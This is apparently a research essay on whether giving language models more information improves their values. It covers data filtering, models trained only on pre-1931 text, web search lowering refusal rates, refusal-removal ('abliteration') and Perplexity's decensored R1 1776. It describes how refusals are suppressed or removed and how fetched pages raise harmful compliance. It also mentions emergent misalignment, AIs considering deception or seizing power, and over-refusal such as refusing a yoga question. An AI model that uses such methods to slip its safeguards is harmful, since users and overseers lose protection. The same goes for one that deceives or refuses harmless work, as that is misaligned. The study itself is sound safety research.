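Filtering can also remove knowledge, with no sign of a change in values. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, even if users altered them. They trained models of the same size as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, and the unfiltered model in that paper started from one of theirs. Their strictest filter removed pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which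 made up 8.4% of the total.

The filtered models did much worse on a test of such knowledge, and no better than chance on a version in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected only by post-training.

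The filtered models couldn't recall certain facts, but they still used those facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer by reading a short scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when the abstracts were supplied. Connecting such a model to a search engine would therefore undo much of the filter's effect. This result is close to what the capability claim predicts, although the experiment wasn't designed to detect a change in values. The models had no training as assistants, and the test measured only their knowledge.

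To reconcile their success with the results on toxic text, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or to comply with harmful requests. They propose that a filter can keep out precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, while a propensity doesn't require such knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. They also suspect that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but that it has no similar need for facts about viruses.

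Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this distinction. Their filter reduced a propensity, at least before post-training. But the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic answers, with questions such as whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. Its scores were closer to those from random answers. Tice and colleagues think this was because its training data contained too little text about how an AI system should behave.

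### Why the content matters more than the amount

The experiments by Tice and colleagues count against the capability claim. Their models had the same design and fairly similar abilities, and their average scores on seven standard tests differed by at most four percentage points, but they made very different choices. If those choices are evidence of values, the models' training text helped shape their values.

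These results don't support the claim that access to information improves an AI's values. The comparison closest to lifting a restriction is between the filtered and unfiltered models, and the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer more often. Adding text about aligned AI helped much more than filtering did, but researchers had commissioned that text to describe the conduct they wanted, so adding it didn't give the model information that had been withheld.

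The two models trained on synthetic documents were given about the same amount of extra text about the same situations. One chose the misaligned answer to 51% of the article questions and the other to 9%. So the amount of text about AI in a model's training data doesn't determine which way its behaviour moves. Someone has to decide which choices the documents present as good, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad values could use techniques like theirs to produce models with those values.

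The models trained without text about AI weren't the safest either. The best models were trained on a great deal of text about misbehaviour, because many of the documents about aligned AI described an AI that considered deceiving people or seizing power and decided against it. Combining the filter with these documents lowered the rate on article questions from 9% to 4%, but this advantage largely disappeared after post-training.

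### What the test can't measure

Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so Tice and colleagues couldn't check whether a model that chose the answer of obeying its developers would actually obey them when it had access to their computers. A model's answers don't always match its actions. In the Anthropic experiment, ordinary alignment training made the models behave safely in conversation, but they remained misaligned when they acted as agents.

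The documents also closely matched the article questions. They included 2,800 descriptions of an AI making the right choice in each situation, so to some extent the model had already seen the answers. The textbook questions are a better test, but the same AI wrote them in the same style. In several of the published examples, the aligned answer concedes a drawback with the words "even though", while the misaligned answer gives a justification. A model could do well on both sets by learning to prefer answers that sound like reluctant obedience. Researchers could check this by rewriting the answers so that both concede a drawback.

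O'Brien and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained models on deliberately false biology. The training often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because familiarity with the subject helped them exploit clues in the questions.

Some evidence suggests that the questions about AI do measure something broader than phrasing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues also trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The resulting models chose the misaligned answer much more often, although the training had nothing to do with the questions. Earlier research had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model misaligned in general,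 which is called emergent misalignment.

That experiment also showed that the aligned documents, which described well-behaved AIs, gave no consistent protection. The model trained on them and then on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

### Later evidence and criticism

Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on almost two million further conversations, made up of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. But in an earlier Alignment Forum post about the project, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, they had reported that such training moved the models back towards their behaviour before post-training. It therefore remains uncertain how stable the effects are.

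Critics had already doubted that pretraining matters this much. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by a group that forecasts AI progress, calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. The group points out that Claude 4's pretraining data included plenty of science fiction, but the model mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The group expects post-training to matter much more, including the stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error.

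Results from the comparison models give this some support. OLMo-2, a model of similar size trained without the special documents, chose the misaligned answer on only 8% of the article questions when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained throughout on text about aligned AI chose it on 9%. OLMo-2 differs from the other models in too many ways to show that post-training was responsible for its low score, but its result does show that a developer can get a low score without documents written for the purpose. On the other hand, Claude's good behavior in ordinary conversation doesn't show what it would do in situations that its post-training never covered, where a habit learned in pretraining would be most likely to persist.

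Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and training in long reasoning, both of which developers now use heavily. Studies of related methods, which mostly add documents between pretraining and post-training, have begun to include them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes their findings as mixed. In one study, documents based on a written constitution for the model improved its behaviour as an agent in unfamiliar tests, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear during training in reasoning and brought no clear gain in realistic conversations or tasks. A third found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure.

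## Language models whose reading stops in 1913 or 1930

Tice and colleagues filtered one subject out of a model's training text, whereas a cutoff date removes everything written afterwards, on every subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model that they trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion tokens of training text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

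Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computing as talkie, but on text from the modern web. That text covers almost a century of history, science and argument missing from talkie's. If the improvement claim holds for training text, the twin should tend to have better values than talkie.

On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge, and the two perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The twin's training text is more recent and also has fewer scanning errors, which probably explains part of the remaining difference. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human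 transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, a team of economic historians, built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, they argue that such cutoffs are necessary because no prompt can fully remove a modern model's knowledge of later events.

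### How later text got in

A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* mentions that the 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, and that library catalogues sometimes list the wrong year. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to discard documents containing anachronistic words and phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

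Asking such a model about the future won't reliably reveal what it has learned. The Decoder reports that when someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their text, but they hadn't expected that the catalogue would sometimes date a journal by the year its first volume appeared. Later volumes therefore passed the filter. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

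Ranke-4B's developers also try to prevent leaks. DGoettlich, who works on the model, explained on the forum Hacker News (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the team drops documents with doubtful dates. If a document has several possible dates, they use the latest. During training, they check that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

Luo and colleagues measured leaks by asking models about historical events and counting the answers that contained correct details not given in the question. The conversational version of talkie gave such details for 0.9% of events after 1930, and TypewriterLM for at most 0.6% of events after 1913. These rates are low partly because the models retain few historical details. Even for events before their cutoffs, the same versions gave correct details only 53.3% and 20.3% of the time, respectively.

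As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, leaked values would be harder to detect because there is no list of dated moral opinions to check a model against. A volume of congressional records from the 1960s contains arguments for civil rights as well as the date of the Act.

### Twelve moral questions

The best evidence about talkie's values comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They wrote twelve unfinished sentences based on old opinion polls. One is based on a 1936 question about whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Their version describes a married woman taking a paying job in that situation and stops at "is", for the model to complete with a judgement and a reason.

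The other items concern contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly homosexual teacher. Yakura and colleagues needed the items for an experiment that tested whether interacting with a model whose training text ends in 1930 would weaken the belief that people used to be more moral. In the experiment, 240 people tried to predict a model's answers.

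They put each item 25 times to talkie and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model gave a one-word judgement, then a reason of at most twelve words. They then chose one answer per item to represent each model, preferring the side that model took most often. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items.

Yakura and colleagues don't say which ten, and they print none of GPT-5.5's answers. They do print three of talkie's.

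| Item | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty for murder | Justifiable | No punishment is too severe for such a dreadful crime |
| Spanking a child who misbehaves | Justifiable | It stops the child from doing worse |
| Marriage between people of different races | Unsuccessful | Racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage" |

Since the models agreed on only two items, GPT-5.5 must have taken the opposite side on at least one of these three.

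The disagreement would probably be smaller across moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, and for four of the items they started from survey questions on which public opinion had moved furthest. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, because in 94 of 300 earlier attempts it had commented on the question instead of answering it. On euthanasia and spanking, repeated attempts produced answers on both sides, so one verdict per model hides some of the variation.

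Talkie's answers also don't show what people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers on the eight items based on Gallup polls with the majority answer in the oldest available poll, and five matched. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because all the polls date from after 1930. The people who got into print were not typical of the population, either. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* finds that talkie's personas tend to have the professions of well-off, literate people, such as physicians and journalists.

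### Modern judges in the training

After pretraining talkie, Levine and colleagues trained it to hold a conversation. They began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference books. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie to favour the answers Claude rated higher. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6.

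Levine and colleagues accept that this training makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the training, one earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Claude was supposed to judge only whether talkie followed instructions, but it may also have favoured answers with a more modern moral tone. This could have moved some of talkie's verdicts towards those of GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether the training affected the twelve items, because *Time Machine Experiments* states in one appendix that the historical model had no such training and in another that the version in the experiment did.

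Luo and colleagues took more care to keep modern language out. Apart from common function words such as "the" and "this", each of TypewriterLM's training answers could use only words from the old passage it was based on. Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for 1,000 of the examples, which people then checked. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events and the meanings of words, but not on moral questions. Göttlich and colleagues say that Ranke-4B reproduces the moral judgements of its period more reliably than a modern model told to play a role, but their article gives no measurements.

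### The missing comparison with the twin

GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, abilities, post-training and the period its training text comes from. Any of these could explain the ten disagreements. The twin would be a much better comparison, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it in future versions of their experiment. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that puts the same moral questions to talkie and its twin.

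*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. It measured the probability each model assigned to a passage from a period text and to several wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions with missing words or phrases, the version of talkie without post-training assigned the highest probability to the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin.

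The same method would work for moral questions. Researchers could give both models the sentence about spanking and compare the probabilities of "justifiable" and "wrong" as the next word. They wouldn't need modern judges, or have to force an answer from a model that tends to avoid taking sides. But Underwood and colleagues caution that a model trained on old texts may not represent how the people who wrote them thought.

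### Facts and opinions in the same text

Suppose researchers run this test and find that the twin approves of interracial marriage while talkie disapproves. The twin's training text contains facts that talkie's lacks, such as decades of evidence about how these couples and their children have fared. It also contains decades of writing that condemns the old laws against such marriages. By learning to predict that writing, the twin could learn to repeat the judgments in it without using any of the evidence. The result wouldn't show that the facts had improved the twin's values.

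Evidence of happy marriages might not have changed talkie's judgement, even though the reason it gave, that racial differences ruin a marriage, is a factual claim. Each model had to give its judgement before its reason, and across repeated attempts the judgements recurred but the reasons almost never did. This suggests that talkie was producing a justification for a judgement it would have given anyway. If that justification were corrected, it might only produce another.

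Facts could also have influenced the twin indirectly. Many people changed their minds about race after learning what the Nazis had done, and some of them wrote books. If the twin learned its opinions from those books, then knowledge improved the writers' values and the twin copied the result. That would support the hope that knowledge improves people, but it wouldn't show that a machine given only the facts would reach the same conclusions.

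A language model that copies opinions will copy bad ones too. A version of Ranke-4B with a cutoff in the 1940s could have learned from a lot of wartime propaganda that wasn't in the 1913 version's training data, and its values might be worse as a result.

People scoring the answers in 2026 grew up with the same later opinions that are in the twin's training text, so they will tend to prefer the twin's answers. That preference may be fair on interracial marriage, where the older view led to cruelty. But people today still disagree about abortion, the death penalty and gun permits, so where the models differ on those subjects, neither model's answers are clearly better.

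### Training on facts without the opinions

Yakura and colleagues suggest training two copies of a 1930 model on different accounts of the next twenty years, one that includes the Second World War and one that leaves it out. Researchers would have to write the second account themselves, because nearly all writing from the period refers to the war. The purpose would be to see how people respond when they question models with different histories. This version wouldn't separate facts from opinions, because the account with the war would include what people thought about it.

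A version with four copies could separate them. Each copy would start from the same 1930 model and receive the same amount of extra text. For spanking, the texts might look like this:

| Extra text | Example |
|---|---|
| More writing from before 1931 | Old household manuals |
| New facts only | Records of how children who were or weren't spanked behaved years later |
| New opinions only | Essays calling spanking cruel, with no new evidence |
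| Both | The records and the essays |

If facts alone improve a model's values, the copy trained on the records should become less favourable to spanking than the one trained on old manuals. If only the copies trained on the essays change, the model is probably adopting the opinions it reads. Researchers could also train another copy on invented records in which spanking works well. If that copy became more favourable to spanking, it would show that the model responds to evidence, but also that evidence can shift its view in either direction.

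Even a change caused by real records might not be a change in values. If a model approves of spanking because it wants children to behave, learning that spanking makes them behave worse would change its verdict but not its aim, as with Williams's man and the bottle of petrol. Researchers could check by stating the consequences in the question, such as that spanking would certainly improve the child's behaviour. A copy that had come to care more about the child's pain should still be more likely to object.

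Writing records with no opinions in them would be difficult. Choosing to record children's injuries but not their school marks suggests what matters, and words such as "beating" and "discipline" carry a judgement. If a modern language model wrote the records, it might also add its own attitudes. A limit on vocabulary like the one for TypewriterLM would help with the wording, but researchers would still have to choose which facts to include.

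Training several copies is practical at a small scale. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes three small models of classical Chinese that have the same design and training schedule but different cutoffs. Each took about four hours to train on one processor. Adding later court records improved the model's predictions of text about events after 1840. But models this small would be of little use for moral questions, and even talkie might be too weak to connect a table of children's outcomes with a question about spanking. If the table didn't change a copy's verdict, researchers would need to check that the copy could use it to answer a factual question, such as which children got into more trouble, before treating the unchanged verdict as evidence that facts don't affect the copy's values.

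## Language models given web search or stripped of refusals

After a model has finished training, a developer can also lift restrictions on it by connecting it to a search engine or by removing its trained tendency to refuse requests. Only the search engine gives the model new information.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of adding search and removing refusals in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral. They tested each model with no look-up, with Wikipedia and with the open web. They also tested public variants of the models modified to suppress the internal activity that leads to refusals. They ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had no such variant.

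### More accurate answers and fewer refusals

LLaMA answered questions more accurately when it could look up information. A language model trained as a grader checked LLaMA's answers against reference documents and scored them from 1 to 5. With look-up, the average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on Wikipedia questions and from 3.30 to 3.68 on questions about the wider web.

Yu and colleagues then used four tests of bias and harm: 538 questions about stereotypes, 424 items about discrimination, 200 unsafe requests, and 250 tasks that involve misusing websites, for example to harass someone. The table shows how often two of the models refused. The web results come from the more accurate of two web agents.

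| Test | LLaMA, no look-up | LLaMA, web | LLaMA, unrestricted | Qwen, no look-up | Qwen, web | Qwen, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 80% | 46% | 74% | 90% | 58% | 13% |
| Discrimination | 75% | 39% | 47% | 79% | 43% | 16% |
| Unsafe requests | 98% | 88% | 79% | 96% | 55% | 6% |
| Website tasks | 82% | 62% | 58% | 90% | 67% | 10% |

On both tests of bias, LLaMA refused less often with web access than its unrestricted variant did without it. But the "unrestricted" variant still refused most of the stereotype questions and unsafe requests, so this result is less striking than it sounds. Qwen's unrestricted variant had lost nearly all its refusals, a much larger effect than web access had.

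The grader also scored how safe the answers were, with 5 as the safest. These are the averages for the website tasks.

| Model | No look-up | Wikipedia | Web | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.82 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 2.72 |
| LLaMA | 4.71 | 4.29 | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Gemma | 4.44 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 2.91 |
| Mistral | 4.16 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.59 | 4.10 | 4.06 | – |

Every model became less safe with look-up. In the tests of harm, only two models with look-up behaved less safely than unrestricted models without it, both on the website tasks, although Yu and colleagues say this happened often. Mistral with web access scored lower than its unrestricted variant, but by much less than the margin of error. LLaMA scored lower only in an extra experiment with another method of searching Wikipedia, by 3.54 to 3.61. On the 200 unsafe requests, LLaMA's safety score fell only from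 4.96 to 4.88 with web access, so most of its extra answers can't have been very harmful. Qwen's score fell from 4.91 to 4.14.

The stereotype questions are harder to interpret. In the original test, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which is more likely to be the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Since a search engine can't find anything about an imaginary meeting, Yu and colleagues shortened the question to whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. Employment statistics can answer that, so a model that looks it up may be doing better than one that refuses.

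### Where the harmful content came from

Poor search results don't seem to explain the fall in safety. Yu and colleagues gave LLaMA a better method of searching Wikipedia, which found 49.7% of the relevant documents in its top five results, up from 16.8%. LLaMA's safety scores were often slightly better than with the poorer search, but they remained below its scores without search. A single retrieved document caused most of the fall, and adding more had little further effect. On 250 harmless requests, web access made no significant difference to safety.

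One proposed explanation is that a retrieved document leads a model to treat a harmful request as a summarising job. Another is that instructions to search and answer compete with its safety training. Either way, the models received new instructions along with the new information. Reminding LLaMA to consider ethics raised its refusal rate on the website tasks from 62% to 79%, close to the original 82%. On the discrimination test, the same reminder raised it only from 39% to 49%.

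In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated the effect of a page's content from the effect of using a tool. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests along with real web pages, some opposing the harmful behaviour and some that would help with it. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance.

| Page the model fetched | Average harm score |
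|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| Relevant page opposing the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Relevant page enabling the behaviour | 2.91 |

The models' scores averaged 2.66 across all the relevant pages they fetched themselves, and 2.47 when the researchers put the same text directly into the prompt. Most of the increase therefore occurred without the search tool, though the tool accounted for some of it.

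The third row is surprising because those pages warned and argued against what the user wanted, yet they raised the harm score in seven of the eight models. The rise was statistically reliable in five. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and the answers resembled what the model would write without its safeguards more than they resembled the page. When Nawal and colleagues masked the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the page's opposition to it, the models refused again. The researchers conclude that the harmful content came from the model, and that reading about the subject made the model more likely to produce it.

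This is evidence against the improvement claim for look-up, since reasons not to do something are the kind of information that should improve an agent's conduct. It doesn't fit the capability claim well either, because the warnings didn't teach the models how to do harm but made them more willing to use what they already knew. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the effect would presumably disappear once the page was removed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because pages with different attitudes also differed in length and source.

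### What a refusal measures

A refusal can express a value, follow a rule or be an error, and a refusal rate counts all three together. The rate can therefore fall without any increase in harm. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 39 of those and 36 of the harmless ones. If looking things up helped it recognise those 36 as harmless, its refusal rate would fall from 75% to 39%, the same drop LLaMA showed on the discrimination test.

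LLaMA probably wasn't only correcting mistakes, because its score for avoiding bias on that test also fell, from 3.67 to 2.85. But the scoring guide reserved full marks for answers that explained what was wrong with the request, so the score partly measured refusals again. Even counting refusals is difficult. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes an automatic judge that miscounted partial refusals and needed new instructions.

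A model can refuse a request without judging it harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers strengthened a model's internal activity associated with refusing, and it then declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous".

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent harm and refusal separately. In one example, they followed a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room with a second question asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's internal activity towards harmfulness could make the model answer yes, while shifting it towards refusal tended to leave its answer at no. When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, their internal activity mostly resembled their activity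 on other harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had been trained to comply with harmful requests, and found that their internal representation of harm had barely changed. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, much as the orthogonality thesis allows a mind to know that torture is wrong without caring. This doesn't show that the models cared about harm before that training. They may have learned to refuse harmful requests because their developers rewarded refusals, in which case the later training removed a learned rule about when to refuse.

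A model that refuses out of concern for a possible victim should keep refusing when the danger to that victim stays the same. Fetching a page of warnings doesn't make a harmful request safer, so the results from Nawal and colleagues suggest that many of these models' refusals reflect at most a weak value. A better test would look for the same concern outside refusals, for instance by checking whether a model that declines to help a fraudster also warns a user who is about to be defrauded.

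Removing refusals can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and unrestricted versions of models from two families on decisions that contained nothing objectionable. The ordinary versions didn't refuse any of their 10,800 decisions, so refusals weren't hiding any of their answers. The unrestricted versions still differed from them in optimism and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The paper calls these changes "collateral damage". Because the effect depends on the model family, it gives little support to the idea that removing refusals reveals better values underneath.

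### DeepSeek-R1 without political censorship

The argument for lifting a restriction is strongest when the restriction made a model withhold the truth. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, refused many questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, and answered others with official positions. *R1dacted* (2025) describes similar behaviour, including template-like answers that praised China without answering the question, in DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that was used in R1's training. V3 showed this behaviour much less often than R1, which suggests that later training strengthened the censorship.

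R1's refusals seem to follow a rule about particular subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers differed significantly from those of other, mostly Western, models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on a comparison set. Amazon's hosted version of R1 did not differ this way on the sensitive questions, so the behaviour may depend partly on how a company runs the model.

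The American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of R1, in February 2025. eWeek quotes the company as saying it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* illustrates why this mattered commercially with the example of a financial analyst who might want to know how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

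*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains the procedure:

1. Experts identified about 300 subjects that are censored in China.
2. Perplexity built a classifier to detect text about them in several languages.
3. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out those with personal information.
4. It produced factual answers to the prompts, with reasoning in R1's usual style.
5. It trained R1 on the prompts and answers.

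Perplexity therefore removed the model's refusals and also taught it what to say instead. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company didn't disclose where the new answers came from.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. People and AI judges assessed how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. The model's page, *R1 1776*, calls it "uncensored" and reports that it was on par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

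Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft ran their own comparison with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them, and their figures imply that the original R1 answered about 45%. They also found that R1 1776's answers were factual but sometimes followed a template and were less relevant than those of MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's rival version of R1.

An independent audit found that rounding R1 1776's parameters to save memory could bring back its refusals. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it discussed the political subjects they tested. When they stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers, it refused to discuss ten groups of these subjects, and said it couldn't answer when asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision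 version but was offering customers the rounded one, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025.

### Whether truthful answers mean better values

R1 1776 improves on R1 by giving users true information that R1 withheld. Its values on these subjects also changed, in the weak sense that a language model's values are its measured tendencies to answer or refuse. But Perplexity made this change by training the model to give the new answers. The same training with 40,000 false answers would presumably have produced a new kind of censorship.

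A stronger claim is that R1 1776 became more honest in general. It should then also be more willing to admit that its code doesn't work, or to criticise Perplexity when the facts justify it. Perplexity's tests couldn't detect such a change because they measured evasion on sensitive subjects and skill at reasoning. The audit of the rounded version gives some reason to doubt the claim. Storing the parameters less precisely brought the refusals back, which shouldn't have happened if honesty had replaced the old rule.

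*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compares a Qwen model with a version whose refusals were removed. In traditional Chinese characters, the original model was about equally likely to agree that the Chinese army fired on civilians in 1989 (57%) and to agree with a denial (58%). The version without refusals favoured the true statement over the denial by 63 to 85 percentage points, depending on the script. The original model must already have had the relevant knowledge, since removing its refusals supplied no new text.

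Removing refusals led the model to disclose a fact about 1989, but the same version still agreed, with a probability of 77% to 98%, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. To change that position, a developer would have to decide what the model should say and train it further.

A model that discusses politics more openly also isn't necessarily less willing to help someone do harm. Rager and colleagues found that the version of R1 1776 they audited still refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, just as R1 did. Hassan and colleagues tested R1, R1 1776 and their own MAI-DS-R1 on 320 harmful requests. MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful answers less than half as often as either of the others.

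Microsoft had trained its model on about 350,000 examples on blocked subjects and 110,000 safety examples. R1 1776 was just as willing to discuss politics, so the safety examples more likely explain the difference. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, but the result still bears on Musk's warning that forcing an AI to say false things could make it dangerous. If R1's political falsehoods had been a major cause of its harmful answers, removing them should have helped R1 1776 more than it did. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company's model discusses the formerly blocked subjects freely but remains restrictive about instructions for violence, so a developer can evidently lift political restrictions while tightening those on harmful answers.

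### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence about models looking things up comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Yu and colleagues tested whether size matters by comparing four versions of Gemma, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These are their refusal rates.

| Gemma's parameters | Unsafe requests, no look-up | Unsafe requests, Wikipedia | Website tasks, no look-up | Website tasks, Wikipedia |
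|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99% | 68% | 82% | 24% |
| 4 billion | 99% | 78% | 90% | 59% |
| 12 billion | 99% | 87% | 92% | 57% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 94% | 91% | 70% |

The effect of look-up shrank from 31 percentage points to 6 on the unsafe requests and from 58 to 21 on the website tasks. A model with 27 billion parameters is still small by current standards. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent with a browser, refused 79% of the unsafe requests, compared with 97% for a baseline model without tools, though the two may have differed in other ways.

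Nawal and colleagues also tested six larger models. Pages opposing the harmful behaviour raised the harm scores of all six. The increase was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models, compared with 0.45 for the average open model. Without a page, Claude's average harm score was 1.00, the lowest possible. The difference between Claude and Gemini suggests that a developer's safety training matters at least as much as a model's size.

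All these models are now old. The leading models of 2026 may have had more safety training with search tools switched on, which would make the effect even smaller. But a rare failure to refuse could matter more in a stronger model. If the harmful content comes from what a model has already learned, a model that has learned more about dangerous subjects can reveal more.

Results about removed refusals are harder to extend to closed models such as GPT and Claude, because outsiders can't alter their internal activity. Most of this work relies on small models, but anyone can download the full version of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so Perplexity's experiment shows that training can restore suppressed facts in a large model. Only the developers of the strongest closed models can test whether removing refusals would also change those models' unrelated decisions.
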